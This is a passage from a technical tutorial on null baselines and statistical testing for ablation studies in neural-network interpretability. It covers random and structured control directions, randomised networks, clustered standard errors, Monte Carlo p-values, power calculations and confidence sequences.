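Each baseline rules out one alternative explanation and leaves others open. If ablating a latent does more damage than ablating a random direction, the damage is not just the effect of ablating any direction. But any edit of the same size might do as much damage, and so might ablating any latent that fires as often.

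| Baseline | Rival explanation it rules out | Rival it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random direction | Removing any direction has this effect | Removing more of the activation does more damage, whatever the direction |
| Random direction, edit of the same length | Any edit of this length has this effect | The network is more sensitive wherever activations vary a lot |
| Random direction with the activations' covariance | Any direction of typical variation has this effect | Any real feature has this effect |
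| Random direction, same disruption on unrelated prompts | The edit disrupts the model in general | Other meaningful directions work as well |
| Real latent of similar firing rate and strength | Any latent this active has this effect | The effect has little to do with the latent's label |
| Direction built from shuffled labels | The construction method gives such directions even for meaningless labels | A direction for another task works as well |
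| Direction built for another task | Any task direction has this effect | The edit works by a route the network does not normally use |
| Same network with random weights | Inputs, architecture and analysis give this result without training | Several incompatible explanations fit the trained network |
| Sparse autoencoder with random parts | A dictionary that learned less would do as well | The latents are not the network's own units |

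### What ablating a random direction removes

Let $h$ be an activation with $d$ dimensions and $u$ a unit vector drawn uniformly from all directions. Zeroing the activation along $u$ changes $h$ to $h - (h^\top u)u$, so the squared length of the removed part is

$$(h^\top u)^2 = \sum_i \sum_k h_i h_k u_i u_k.$$

1. When $i$ and $k$ differ, $u_i u_k$ averages zero, because $u$ is equally likely to point either way along each coordinate.
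2. The squares $u_i^2$ add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$.
3. Only the terms $h_i^2/d$ remain, and they sum to $\lVert h\rVert^2/d$.

Averaging over prompts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h^\top u)^2\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert^2}{d}.$$

For mean ablation, the same argument gives the total variance of the activations divided by $d$.

This comparison is usually unfair because activations are larger in some directions than in others. Suppose the mean squared norm is 7,680 in 768 dimensions, and ten directions share 90 per cent of it equally. Ablating a random direction removes 10 from the squared norm on average, while ablating one of the ten strong directions removes 691. Ablating a feature along a strong direction therefore makes an edit about eight times as long as the control's. Even if the output were equally sensitive to all directions, the feature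 would look about eight times as important.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, reports an ablation with a control of this kind. On 100 requests that conflicted mildly with commonly trained values, Llama-3.3-70B often asked for clarification instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali subtracted the average activation on the other prompts from the average on those where the model asked for clarification, then projected the resulting direction out of the residual stream at all 80 layers. He computed the direction on one half of the prompts, tested the ablation on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

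| Clarifying questions, out of 50 | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction | 19 | 23 |

The random ablation still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses. But the two ablations can remove different amounts of activation, even though both directions are unit vectors. The residual stream has 8,192 dimensions and a median norm of 12.1 at layer 40, so ablating a random direction there removes a component of only about $12.1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.13$. The experiment shows that one can remove an arbitrary direction without changing this behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the same holds for any direction with as much activation as the fitted one.

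### Matching the size and shape of the edit

A researcher can make the random control harder to beat by matching it to the feature in one of four ways.

- Norm. Wherever the feature's ablation subtracts $a_j d_j$, the control subtracts $a_j u$, a vector of the same length in a random direction.
- Covariance. The researcher draws a vector from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations and scales it to unit length. It then tends to point where activations vary. In the example with ten strong directions (and activations that average zero), ablating it removes about 600 instead of 10.
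- Removed energy. The researcher picks a random direction along which ablation removes the same average squared length as the feature's ablation. For a sparse latent, the average is not enough. A latent that fires with strength 50 on one token in 200 loses 12.5 per token on average, close to the random direction's 10. But the latent's ablation makes one large edit, while the random one makes a small edit at every token. The match has to hold token by token.
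- Output disruption. The researcher scales the random edit until it shifts the next-token probabilities as much as the feature's edit does. The prompts for this step should be unrelated to the behaviour under study, because matching on the target prompts would match away the effect itself.

Daniel (2024) shows how much the choice of null baseline can matter. The study tested whether GPT-2 small is especially sensitive to the directions of sparse autoencoder latents. It added vectors of various lengths to the residual stream, mostly at layer 6, over about 2 million tokens, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

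Of the two existing baselines, uniformly random directions were too weak. The other, the direction from the current activation towards a random one with realistic mean and covariance, was too strong. Moving in that direction subtracts part of the current activation, which partly erases whatever the network is representing. Daniel's replacement is the difference between two random activations, neither of which is the current one.

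Latent directions from every autoencoder in the study changed the output more than uniformly random directions did. Compared with the improved baseline, some had larger effects and some had smaller ones, depending on the type of autoencoder and its sparsity. Directions from dictionaries with fewer active latents per token had larger effects. Daniel notes that these directions may align better with the main directions of variation, in which case geometry would still explain part of the difference.

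The improved baseline also weakened an earlier, puzzling finding that replacing an activation with its autoencoder reconstruction changed the output far more than adding a random error of the same length. When the random errors had realistic directions, the reconstruction error no longer looked unusually harmful, though the comparison varied between layers.

These experiments switched on latents that were inactive in the text, whereas an ablation removes something present. The difference may matter, because earlier work cited by Daniel found that ablating a feature had a much greater effect than other perturbations, including doubling it. A norm-matched random control has the same weakness, because the activation has almost no component along $u$, so subtracting $a_j u$ mostly adds a vector that was not there.

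### Real features as controls

Ablating another active latent removes something the network was representing. It is also the natural comparison for a screen, because it shows whether the tested latent matters more than similar latents.

The control should come from the same layer as the target latent and fire about as often and as strongly on the same prompts. For a latent that fires on 0.5 per cent of tokens with a mean strength of 50, a researcher might accept controls that fire on 0.4 to 0.6 per cent with a mean strength of 40 to 60. A control that points in nearly the same direction as the target is a poor choice because it probably shares the target's effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used matched latents in this way and found support for 45 per cent of labels and 0.5 per cent of controls.

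Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used real latents as controls in five language models on four sets of questions. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. They hypothesised that the latents active in both runs support the answer. To test this, they subtracted these shared latents at the answer position of the direct run and measured the drop in the answer's probability.

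Ablating random latents that were active in only one of the runs, equal in number to the shared latents, had an effect close to zero, as did ablating latents from the direct run alone, matched on the norm of the total subtracted vector. Ablating the same number of the most strongly active latents had a slightly larger effect than ablating the shared ones. The two sets probably overlap a good deal, so it is hard to tell whether the shared latents matter because they are shared or because they are strongly active. The norm-matched control supports the first explanation, provided that enough strong latents remain outside the shared set for a close match.

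The main risk of using real features as controls is that some of them are relevant themselves. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 matched controls, 100 of which are relevant, and counts a feature as relevant if its effect exceeds those of 95 per cent of the controls. If the relevant controls have the largest effects, the threshold falls at their median, and a typical relevant feature has only an even chance of passing.

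In this comparison, contamination makes the test too strict, which is usually the safer error. Removing the controls with the largest effects, on the assumption that they must be relevant, would make the test too lenient, because it would also remove irrelevant controls whose effects are large by chance.

### Structured controls in steering experiments

Random and structured controls can lead to opposite conclusions about the same direction. The best examples come from steering experiments, where the researcher adds a direction to the activations. These experiments don't test whether the model depends on the direction, but an ablation study can build its controls in the same ways.

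Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested function vectors, which are averages of attention-head outputs on prompts that demonstrate a task. They added each vector to the model's activations on prompts with scrambled demonstrations, and measured how much the correct answer gained relative to an alternative. A score of 1 means the vector produced the same gain as copying in the activations from an intact prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

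The function vector scored 0.544 on a task where a Qwen model had to turn present tense into past tense, and a random direction of the same length scored 0.175. Three structured directions of the same length scored higher than the function vector, between 0.612 and 0.665, so the random control alone would have made the effect look more specific to the function vector than it was. Two of the three were differences between intact and scrambled prompts for the same task, so their success is not surprising. The third, however, was the function vector for a different task.

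In a Llama model translating English into Spanish, the function vector scored 0.824, while the four control directions ranged from −0.316 to 0.085, so the effect does look specific there. Shih and colleagues chose one task per model because steering worked well on it, so the comparison doesn't show how common either pattern is. The edits were also very large, at 77 and 26 times the typical difference between intact and scrambled prompts. A norm-matched control shows what other edits of that size do, but not whether we can learn much about the network's ordinary computation from edits that large.

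Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared steering directions with three families of controls. The steering directions came from pairs of answers, one that showed a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and one that did not. Raj fixed 109 combinations of direction, layer and strength across four models and seven behaviours, then drew 20 control directions from each family for each combination.

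| Control family | How Raj built it | Combinations where the real direction exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | Random direction of the same length | 96.3% |
| Label-shuffled | Same answer pairs, with the two labels swapped at random | 72.5% |
| Disruption-matched | Random direction scaled to shift predictions equally on prompts about the other six behaviours | 84.4% |

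The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while each control family averaged less than half a point. The last column shows that some of the three control families are harder to beat than others, despite their similar averages. With only 20 controls, even another control direction would exceed the 97.5th percentile about 5 to 10 per cent of the time, and Raj treats these shares as descriptive.

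The label-shuffled controls are probably hardest to beat because they still contain the real direction. Let the activation differences between paired answers have average $m$ and total variance $\tau^2$ around it. Swapping the labels of $N$ pairs at random leaves a component along $m$ of typical size $\lVert m\rVert/\sqrt{N}$ and a remainder of typical size $\tau/\sqrt{N}$. Both shrink at the same rate, so after the researcher rescales the vector to full length, its cosine with the real direction is typically about

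$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert m\rVert^2 + \tau^2}},$$

with a random sign. If $\lVert m\rVert^2$ is a tenth of $\lVert m\rVert^2 + \tau^2$, this is 0.32. For a uniformly random direction in 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.016. The shuffled directions therefore push the behaviour noticeably up or down, and these pushes cancel in the average.

A random direction can also have a consistent effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a model towards or away from story events that change relationships between characters. At the two highest strengths, the single random direction they used as a control also lowered the share of such events. They reported how the steered stories differed from both the unedited model's stories and the control stories, so readers can see how much the control changed the results.

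### Randomising the network

The controls so far all edit the network under study. Another kind of null runs the same analysis on a different network, one that cannot contain the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such comparisons should be routine. It uses "dead salmon" for cases where a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

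The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a 2018 language model, with random weights. The experiment ran 300 film-review sentences through the network, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation in every layer with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The analysis deliberately omits a correction for multiple tests, and according to the paper the correlations would probably not survive one.

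The paper proposes a four-step test for the harder cases, where results are large relative to chance but not relative to a random network.

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Compute it on the trained network, giving $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Randomise the network $B$ times, rerun the whole analysis each time, and record the null statistics $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$.
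4. Calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value keeps the test valid for any number $B$ of random networks. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. This resolution is fine for one claim about a whole analysis, but much too coarse for thousands of separate claims.

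The paper applied the test to three probes, with 100 randomised networks each.

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from BERT | Every layer is clearly better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Accuracy is highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Coordinates of places, from Pythia-160M | Even the input embeddings are far better | The final layers are significantly better |

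A random network does well here because the words carry much of the information, and random layers preserve a lot of it. In the experiment on places, the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. A linear probe on these alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in coordinates, and a probe after all the random layers still explained about 38 per cent. Comparison with the random network thus helps separate what the layers compute from what the input already contains. The other layers of BERT may still encode parts of speech, as the paper stresses. Failing to beat the null also doesn't prove that the trained and random networks are equal, and in the sentiment experiment the trained network tended to do better in later layers.

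*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to randomising every weight. Most need no retraining, and each tests something different.

- Reinitialising a single block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.
- A random rotation of the activations preserves all lengths and angles but mixes the coordinates, so it tests whether individual neurons are special. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can read a rotated activation just as well.
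- A partially trained checkpoint tests whether the structure was there before training finished.
- Shuffled labels test whether the analysis would find a pattern in meaningless categories.

A different trained model can also serve as a null. Before the ablations described earlier, Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to predict whether the model would ask for clarification, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model that had written none of the responses. Much of the signal was therefore in the prompts, some of which were more ambiguous than others. The remaining 14 points or so could reflect the larger model's own decision, or just a more detailed representation of the prompt.

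These nulls are harder to use in the running example, with its 16,384 latents. A dictionary trained on a random network has no latent that corresponds to latent 5,000 of the real one, so the null can only test a summary of the screen, such as the number of latents whose effect exceeds a margin, and not individual latents. A fully random network is also a very weak baseline for ablation effects. It gives "Paris" about the same tiny probability as any other token, so an ablation has hardly any performance to damage. Reinitialising one block of a working network gives a stricter baseline if the network can still do part of the task.

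### Random networks and random dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders need their own null baseline because they are trained to find sparse structure in whatever activations they receive. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights still produced latents that looked interpretable. A random transformer receives real text, so a latent can respond to a particular word without the network having learned anything about it. The result concerns what latents respond to, not the effects of ablating them, but it means that a convincing label is poor evidence that a latent is part of a learned computation or that its ablation effect is real.

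Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the dictionary instead. In one version, they froze the decoder, which holds the latents' directions, at random values and trained the rest. In another, they did the same with the encoder, which sets the latents' strengths. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder could move only a limited distance from its random start.

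The fully frozen versions were only modestly worse at preserving the model's predictions, and the soft-frozen version closely matched one standard type of trained autoencoder. Probes also detected concepts almost as well from the latents of the partly random dictionaries as from those of trained ones. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

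Random dictionaries may do so well partly because they are large. For any activation, the best aligned of 16,384 random directions captures about 17 times as much squared length as an average one. An ablation study that reports its 50 strongest latents should therefore compare them with the 50 strongest from the partly random dictionary, selected by the same screen, rather than with 50 chosen at random. If ablating each set does similar damage, the learned directions have added little.

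### Whether a random network is too easy to beat

One objection to randomised networks is that beating one proves very little, since nobody seriously believes that a trained language model computes at random. This objection is strongest for ablation effects, because a random network has almost no performance for ablation to reduce. It is weaker for probes, as the sentiment result shows, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which even causal methods produced explanations for random networks.

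The paper describes avoiding dead salmons as only "a low bar" and offers two remedies. Researchers can use more specific nulls, such as reinitialising one block, which leave more of the network intact and are harder to beat. They should also check whether the evidence singles out one explanation, a property called identifiability.

Its example is an overdetermined network in which two components, A and B, both copy a binary input, and either is enough to produce the output. Three circuits therefore reproduce the network perfectly, namely A alone, B alone, and both together. All three would easily beat a random network. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out either, because A and B are interchangeable.

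Further interventions do separate the candidate circuits. When the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1. The circuit with B alone wrongly predicts 0, and forcing B to 1 refutes the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Until someone finds them, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

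## From ablation effects to valid p-values, and the power to detect an effect

The network is deterministic, so the randomness behind a p-value comes from whatever the researcher sampled, and the p-value supports conclusions only about the population that sample came from.

### Four sources of randomness

| What the researcher samples | What a small p-value supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
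| Prompts | The average effect differs from zero over all prompts of this kind | Whether another dictionary or network would show it |
| Controls, such as random directions | The effect is unusual among controls of this family | Whether it holds on other prompts |
| Replacement values from other prompts | The effect does not depend on which values the researcher drew | Whether another kind of replacement would give it |
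| Retrained dictionaries or networks | The effect would appear again after another training run | Whether other architectures or training data would give it |

In the running example, sampling prompts adds noise. If the output measure came from text sampled from the model, that sampling would add noise too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends avoiding the noise from sampling text by using next-token probabilities where possible, as the running example does.

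Effects can vary a lot between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every connection between components in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and with a gradient approximation it often exceeded the mean. They also redrew the prompts at random 100 times and used gradient methods to find a circuit each time. On average, two of these circuits shared 56 per cent of the connections that appeared in either.

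More prompts can't show whether a finding would survive retraining the dictionary. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this for dictionaries of two image models. Li trained five dictionaries per setting from different random seeds, paired the latents whose directions agreed best, and ablated the two latents of each pair separately on the same images. The ablation "carried" if the difference between the two output changes was at most half the size of the first change. This happened for 12 to 70 per cent of pairs across three settings, and for none when Li shuffled the pairs or used a dictionary with random directions. So a p-value for latent 5,000 may describe one dictionary's latent rather than something another training run would find.

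Studies that do retrain usually have few runs. Jiang's relative drop of 0.71 for Pythia on the parity task comes from four runs, and a 95 per cent t interval for the mean extends from about 0.15 to beyond 1. The interval would stay wide even with many more test sequences.

### Tokens in one prompt are not independent

Some output measures, such as the change in prediction loss, give one effect per token. Tokens from the same prompt share a topic, a style and often the same active latents, so their effects are not independent observations.

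Suppose there are 500 prompts of 40 tokens each. Across all 20,000 tokens, the effects have a mean of −0.006 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the effects at any two tokens in the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2.

1. Treating the tokens as independent gives a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 0.0021$. The average is 2.8 standard errors from zero, and p is 0.005.
2. With $m$ tokens per prompt and correlation $\rho$, the true variance of the average is larger by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Here that is $1 + 39 \times 0.2 = 8.8$.
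3. The correct standard error is therefore $\sqrt{8.8} \approx 3.0$ times as large, or 0.0063. The average is less than one standard error from zero, and p is 0.34.

If no latent had an effect and every latent had this correlation, the naive test would give p < 0.05 for about half of the 16,384 latents (more than 8,000), while a valid test would do so for about 819.

A clustered standard error corrects for this without assuming one common correlation. With $D_{ic}$ as the effect at token $i$ of prompt $c$, and $n$ as the total number of tokens, the formula in Miller amounts to

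$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(\sum_i (D_{ic} - \bar D)\right)^2}.$$

Clustered standard errors add up the deviations within each prompt before squaring, so deviations that share a sign increase the standard error more. Miller applied this correction to questions that share a passage or are translations of each other. On three benchmarks, the clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the naive ones.

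A simpler solution is to average the effects within each prompt and analyse the 500 averages. This gives each prompt equal weight, whatever its length. Prompts can also be clustered, for example by template or source article, and then the template or article is the sampling unit.

### The t-test, the sign-flip test and the bootstrap

All three methods start from the per-prompt effects $D_j(x)$. Pairing each ablated run with the clean run on the same prompt greatly reduces the standard error. If the log-probability of the correct answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts, comparing clean runs on 500 prompts with ablated runs on 500 others gives a standard error of 0.095. The paired effects in the running example have a standard deviation of 0.10, so the standard error of their mean over 500 prompts is 0.0045. An unpaired study would need about 450 times as many prompts to match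 that precision.

The paired t-test compares the t statistic, $\hat\mu/SE$, with a t distribution. It assumes that the prompts are independent and that the average is approximately normal. The central limit theorem justifies the second assumption when there are many prompts and no small group of them dominates the average. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points.

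The sign-flip test repeatedly reverses the signs of the effects at random while keeping their sizes. The p-value is the share of these sign patterns, counting the original one, whose average effect is at least as far from zero as the observed average. The test doesn't use a normal approximation, but it assumes that under the null the effects are symmetric around zero, so that +0.2 is as likely as −0.2. This is a stronger condition than a zero average, and ablation does not guarantee it.

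The bootstrap, which Michel and colleagues used for attention heads, resamples the prompts with replacement many times and recomputes the average each time. The spread of these averages gives a confidence interval. The method assumes that the sample resembles the population, including its rare and extreme cases. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. It is more useful for medians, ratios and other statistics that have no simple standard error.

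With 500 prompts and a latent that fires on most of them, the three methods usually agree. They diverge for latents that rarely fire.

### Latents that fire on only a few prompts

Suppose a latent fires on $k$ of the 500 prompts and its ablation lowers the output by the same amount on each of those $k$ prompts. The t statistic is then about $\sqrt{k}$ in absolute value, however large the effect, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. The table gives two-sided p-values, which for the bootstrap are twice the share of redraws that contain none of the $k$ prompts.

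| Prompts on which the latent fires | t-test | Bootstrap | Sign-flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.036 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 0.00008 | 0.002 |

If the null is true and the effects are symmetric, four effects of equal size share a sign with probability 1/8, which is exactly the p-value from the sign-flip test. The other two methods give p-values that are too small here. However, with $k$ firing prompts, the sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below $2/2^k$, so it cannot reach 0.05 with only five.

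Heavy tails cause a different problem. If a latent fires on four prompts with an effect of −0.1 each, $t$ is about −2.0. Add a fifth prompt with an effect of −5, and $t$ moves to about −1.1. The extra prompt makes the latent look more harmful on average, but it increases the standard deviation by a larger factor than the mean.

A sample can also miss the tail. Suppose ablating a latent raises the output by about 0.1 on 95 per cent of the prompts where it fires and lowers it by about 1.9 on the rest, so the true average is zero. With 20 firing prompts, there is a 36 per cent chance that none comes from the 5 per cent where ablation lowers the output. All 20 effects are then close to +0.1, and all three methods reject a true null with small p-values. With 100 firing prompts, this chance is 0.6 per cent.

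Setting a minimum number of firing prompts in advance removes the worst cases. Li tested only latents that were active on at least eight images in each of two separate sets. This filter counts firings in the clean runs, so it doesn't depend on the ablation effects.

### Deriving the Monte Carlo p-value

A test against controls uses the same formula as the test against randomised networks. If $b$ of $B$ random controls have an effect at least as large as the feature's, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, derive this formula as follows.

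1. Let $q$ be the share of all possible controls with an effect at least as large as the feature's. This would be the ideal p-value. Under the null, the feature behaves like another random control, so $q$ is uniform between 0 and 1 if there are no ties.
2. For a given $q$, the count $b$ follows a binomial distribution with $B$ trials.
3. Averaging over $q$ makes every count from 0 to $B$ equally likely:

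$$P(b = k) = \int_0^1 \binom{B}{k} q^k (1-q)^{B-k}\,dq = \frac{1}{B+1}.$$

4. The probability of a count of $b$ or lower is therefore $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

The more obvious formula, $b/B$, is an unbiased estimate of $q$ but not a valid p-value. With 20 controls, it is at most 0.05 when $b$ is 0 or 1, which happens 9.5 per cent of the time under the null (2 of 21 cases). It can also be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, where about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even if none has a real effect. In the running example, 500 controls per latent would produce about 33 such zeros.

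The formula also applies to randomly drawn sign flips. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that adding 1 is the same as counting the original data as one of the draws. If a latent fires on six prompts, there are only 64 sign patterns, so the researcher can list them all.

### The resolution limit

With 500 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. To control the false discovery rate (FDR) at 0.1, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) compares the $k$-th smallest p-value with $0.1k/16{,}384$. For $k$ latents at the minimum to pass, we need

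$$\frac{1}{501} \le \frac{0.1\,k}{16{,}384}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k \ge 328.$$

BH will therefore declare either at least 328 latents relevant or none. If 300 latents beat all 500 of their controls and no others come close, BH declares none relevant, even though only about 33 would do so well by chance. For BH to declare a single latent relevant, $1/(B+1)$ must be at most $0.1/16{,}384$, which requires at least 163,839 controls.

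The same number of draws is often enough for fewer tests. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 permutations for each of 204 pairs of vision and language models and applied BH at 0.05. If nine pairs had the smallest possible p-value, they would pass. Jiang also used 500 draws, comparing ablations with random directions, but had only eight primary tests to correct for.

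Sign flips reuse the stored effects, so 163,839 of them need no further runs of the network. A latent that fires on fewer than 19 prompts still can't reach the lone-discovery threshold, because it has too few sign patterns. Each random control needs an ablated run on every prompt, so 163,839 controls on 500 prompts would take about 82 million runs for a single latent. Pooling controls across features avoids most of these runs, but requires a further assumption about which features are comparable.

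### How many prompts a given effect needs

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. For a two-sided test at level $\alpha$ with power $1-\beta$, the required number of independent prompts is

$$n = \left(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta\right)^2 \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the per-prompt effects, $\delta$ is the true average effect, and $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. Miller derives this formula for comparing two models, but it works equally well for clean and ablated runs. For a minimum-effect null, $\delta$ becomes the distance between the true effect and the margin, and $z_\alpha$ replaces $z_{\alpha/2}$.

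Take an effect with a true size of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Null hypothesis | Threshold for p | Prompts for 80 per cent power |
|---|---|---|
| Effect is zero | 0.05 | 545 |
| Effect is zero | 0.1/16,384 | 2,000 |
| Effect is at most 0.01 | 0.05 | 15,500 |
| Effect is at most 0.01 | 0.1/16,384 | 68,000 |

With 500 prompts, the study has a 77 per cent chance of detecting this effect at the 0.05 level, but only about a 3 per cent chance at the threshold that applies if it is the only discovery. The minimum-effect test needs more prompts because the true effect exceeds the margin by only 0.002. For an effect of 0.03, the same test at the 0.05 level would need about 155 prompts.

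A study that finds no effect should report how small an effect it could have detected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which compares circuits extracted from common and rare tokens. They found no reliable evidence that a circuit worked better on the tokens it came from. The smallest accuracy advantage their test could detect with 80 per cent power was between 0.013 and 0.026, depending on the model, so the test could have missed smaller advantages.

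### Spending the forward passes where latents fire

The same 500 prompts provide much more data on some latents than on others. The earlier latent that fires on 4 prompts in 10,000 and changes the log-probability by 2.5 has only an 18 per cent chance of firing at all in 500 prompts. A frequent latent with a far smaller effect is much easier to detect, so a list of significant latents from a fixed set of prompts is biased towards those that fire often.

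Giving every latent the same number of firing prompts reduces this bias. Each clean run shows how strongly all 16,384 latents fire, so the same runs can be used to find firing prompts for every latent. Finding about 50 for the rare latent takes 125,000 clean runs. Ablating each latent on 50 of its firing prompts then takes 819,200 runs, a tenth of the 8,192,000 in the full design. The prompts should be a random sample of those on which the latent fires, not the ones on which it fires most strongly, so that the estimand is the average effect where the latent fires.

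At an assumed 100 forward passes per second, the full design takes about 23 hours. Adding 500 separate controls for every latent would extend that to about 475 days. Even without controls, exact ablation can require too much compute for a larger network, which is why Méloux and colleagues limited their exact calculations to GPT-2 small.

A researcher who uses gradients to choose which latents to ablate needs to run the test on separate prompts. Guo and colleagues chose candidates on 7,063 prompts and measured attributions and ablation effects on 1,755 others.

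### Stopping early without invalidating the result

Researchers often look at the results while a study is running and stop when the results seem clear, which produces extra false positives with an ordinary test. Someone who checks after every 100 prompts, up to 500, and stops at the first p < 0.05 will reject a true null about 14 per cent of the time.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is now the permitted error rate. The researcher can therefore check as often as they like and stop at any point. The simpler version, for scores $Y_t$ between 0 and 1, is based on Hoeffding's inequality and has a half-width of

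$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

The interval at sample size $n$ misses the true average with probability at most $\delta_n$, and these probabilities add up to $\delta$ over all sample sizes.

The second version uses bets. For each candidate average $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\bigr)$$

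after $n$ samples, with each stake $\lambda_t$ chosen from earlier data only. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The confidence sequence keeps every $m$ for which it is still below $1/\delta$. These intervals are narrower when the scores vary little, whereas the Hoeffding width ignores the variance.

One experiment tested smaller versions of a digit classifier. Each trial swapped the values of some hidden units between two images, in both the original network and a smaller one, and checked whether the two networks' predictions still agreed. Another experiment copied the activations of groups of GPT-2 attention heads from clean IOI prompts into corrupted ones and measured how much of the original behaviour returned. The table shows how many samples each method needed to establish a claim with 95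 per cent confidence.

| Claim | Estimate | Hoeffding | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 256 of 512 units, at least 90% agreement | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Same classifier, at least 95% agreement | 99.0% | 6,888 | 252 |
| 13 GPT-2 heads, at least 90% recovery | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 |
| Same heads, at least 95% recovery | 97.2% | More than 2,000 | 357 |

In the classifier experiment, the betting intervals covered the true value at least as often as their confidence level requires, over 500 repetitions of each setup, including a setup with a check after every 10 samples.

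The overall 10- to 30-fold reduction in samples is relative to Hoeffding, which is very conservative. Even when nothing had been removed and the two networks always agreed, the betting method took 64 samples to establish 90 per cent agreement. A one-sided binomial test with a sample size fixed in advance needs only 29 agreements in a row, because $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. The difference is largely due to the betting method allowing the test to stop at any time.

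The scores must also be bounded, but log-probabilities are not. If the researcher in the running example clipped each effect to between −1 and 1, the Hoeffding sequence would need about 418,000 prompts to reach a half-width of 0.012, while an ordinary 95 per cent interval with a fixed sample size needs about 270. So the realistic choice for small effects of single latents is a fixed number of prompts or the betting version.

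Betting also lets the researcher stop drawing controls early. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) develops betting-based tests for permutations and sign flips, and *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte Carlo p-values* (2024) reports that the approach needs substantially fewer permutations than the classical test at similar power.

The resolution limit remains, however. Suppose the feature has beaten its first $t-1$ controls. Under the null, it beats the next one with probability $t/(t+1)$, so a fair bet on that result multiplies the gambler's wealth by at most $(t+1)/t$. After $B$ wins in a row, the wealth is at most

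$$\frac{2}{1} \times \frac{3}{2} \times \cdots \times \frac{B+1}{B} = B+1,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of $1/(B+1)$, the same minimum as before. A lone discovery still takes 163,839 controls. The savings on a large screen come mostly from unpromising latents. If 10 of the first 20 controls have larger effects than the latent, the researcher can give up on it and spend the remaining runs elsewhere.

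## Family-wise error and false discovery rate across many features

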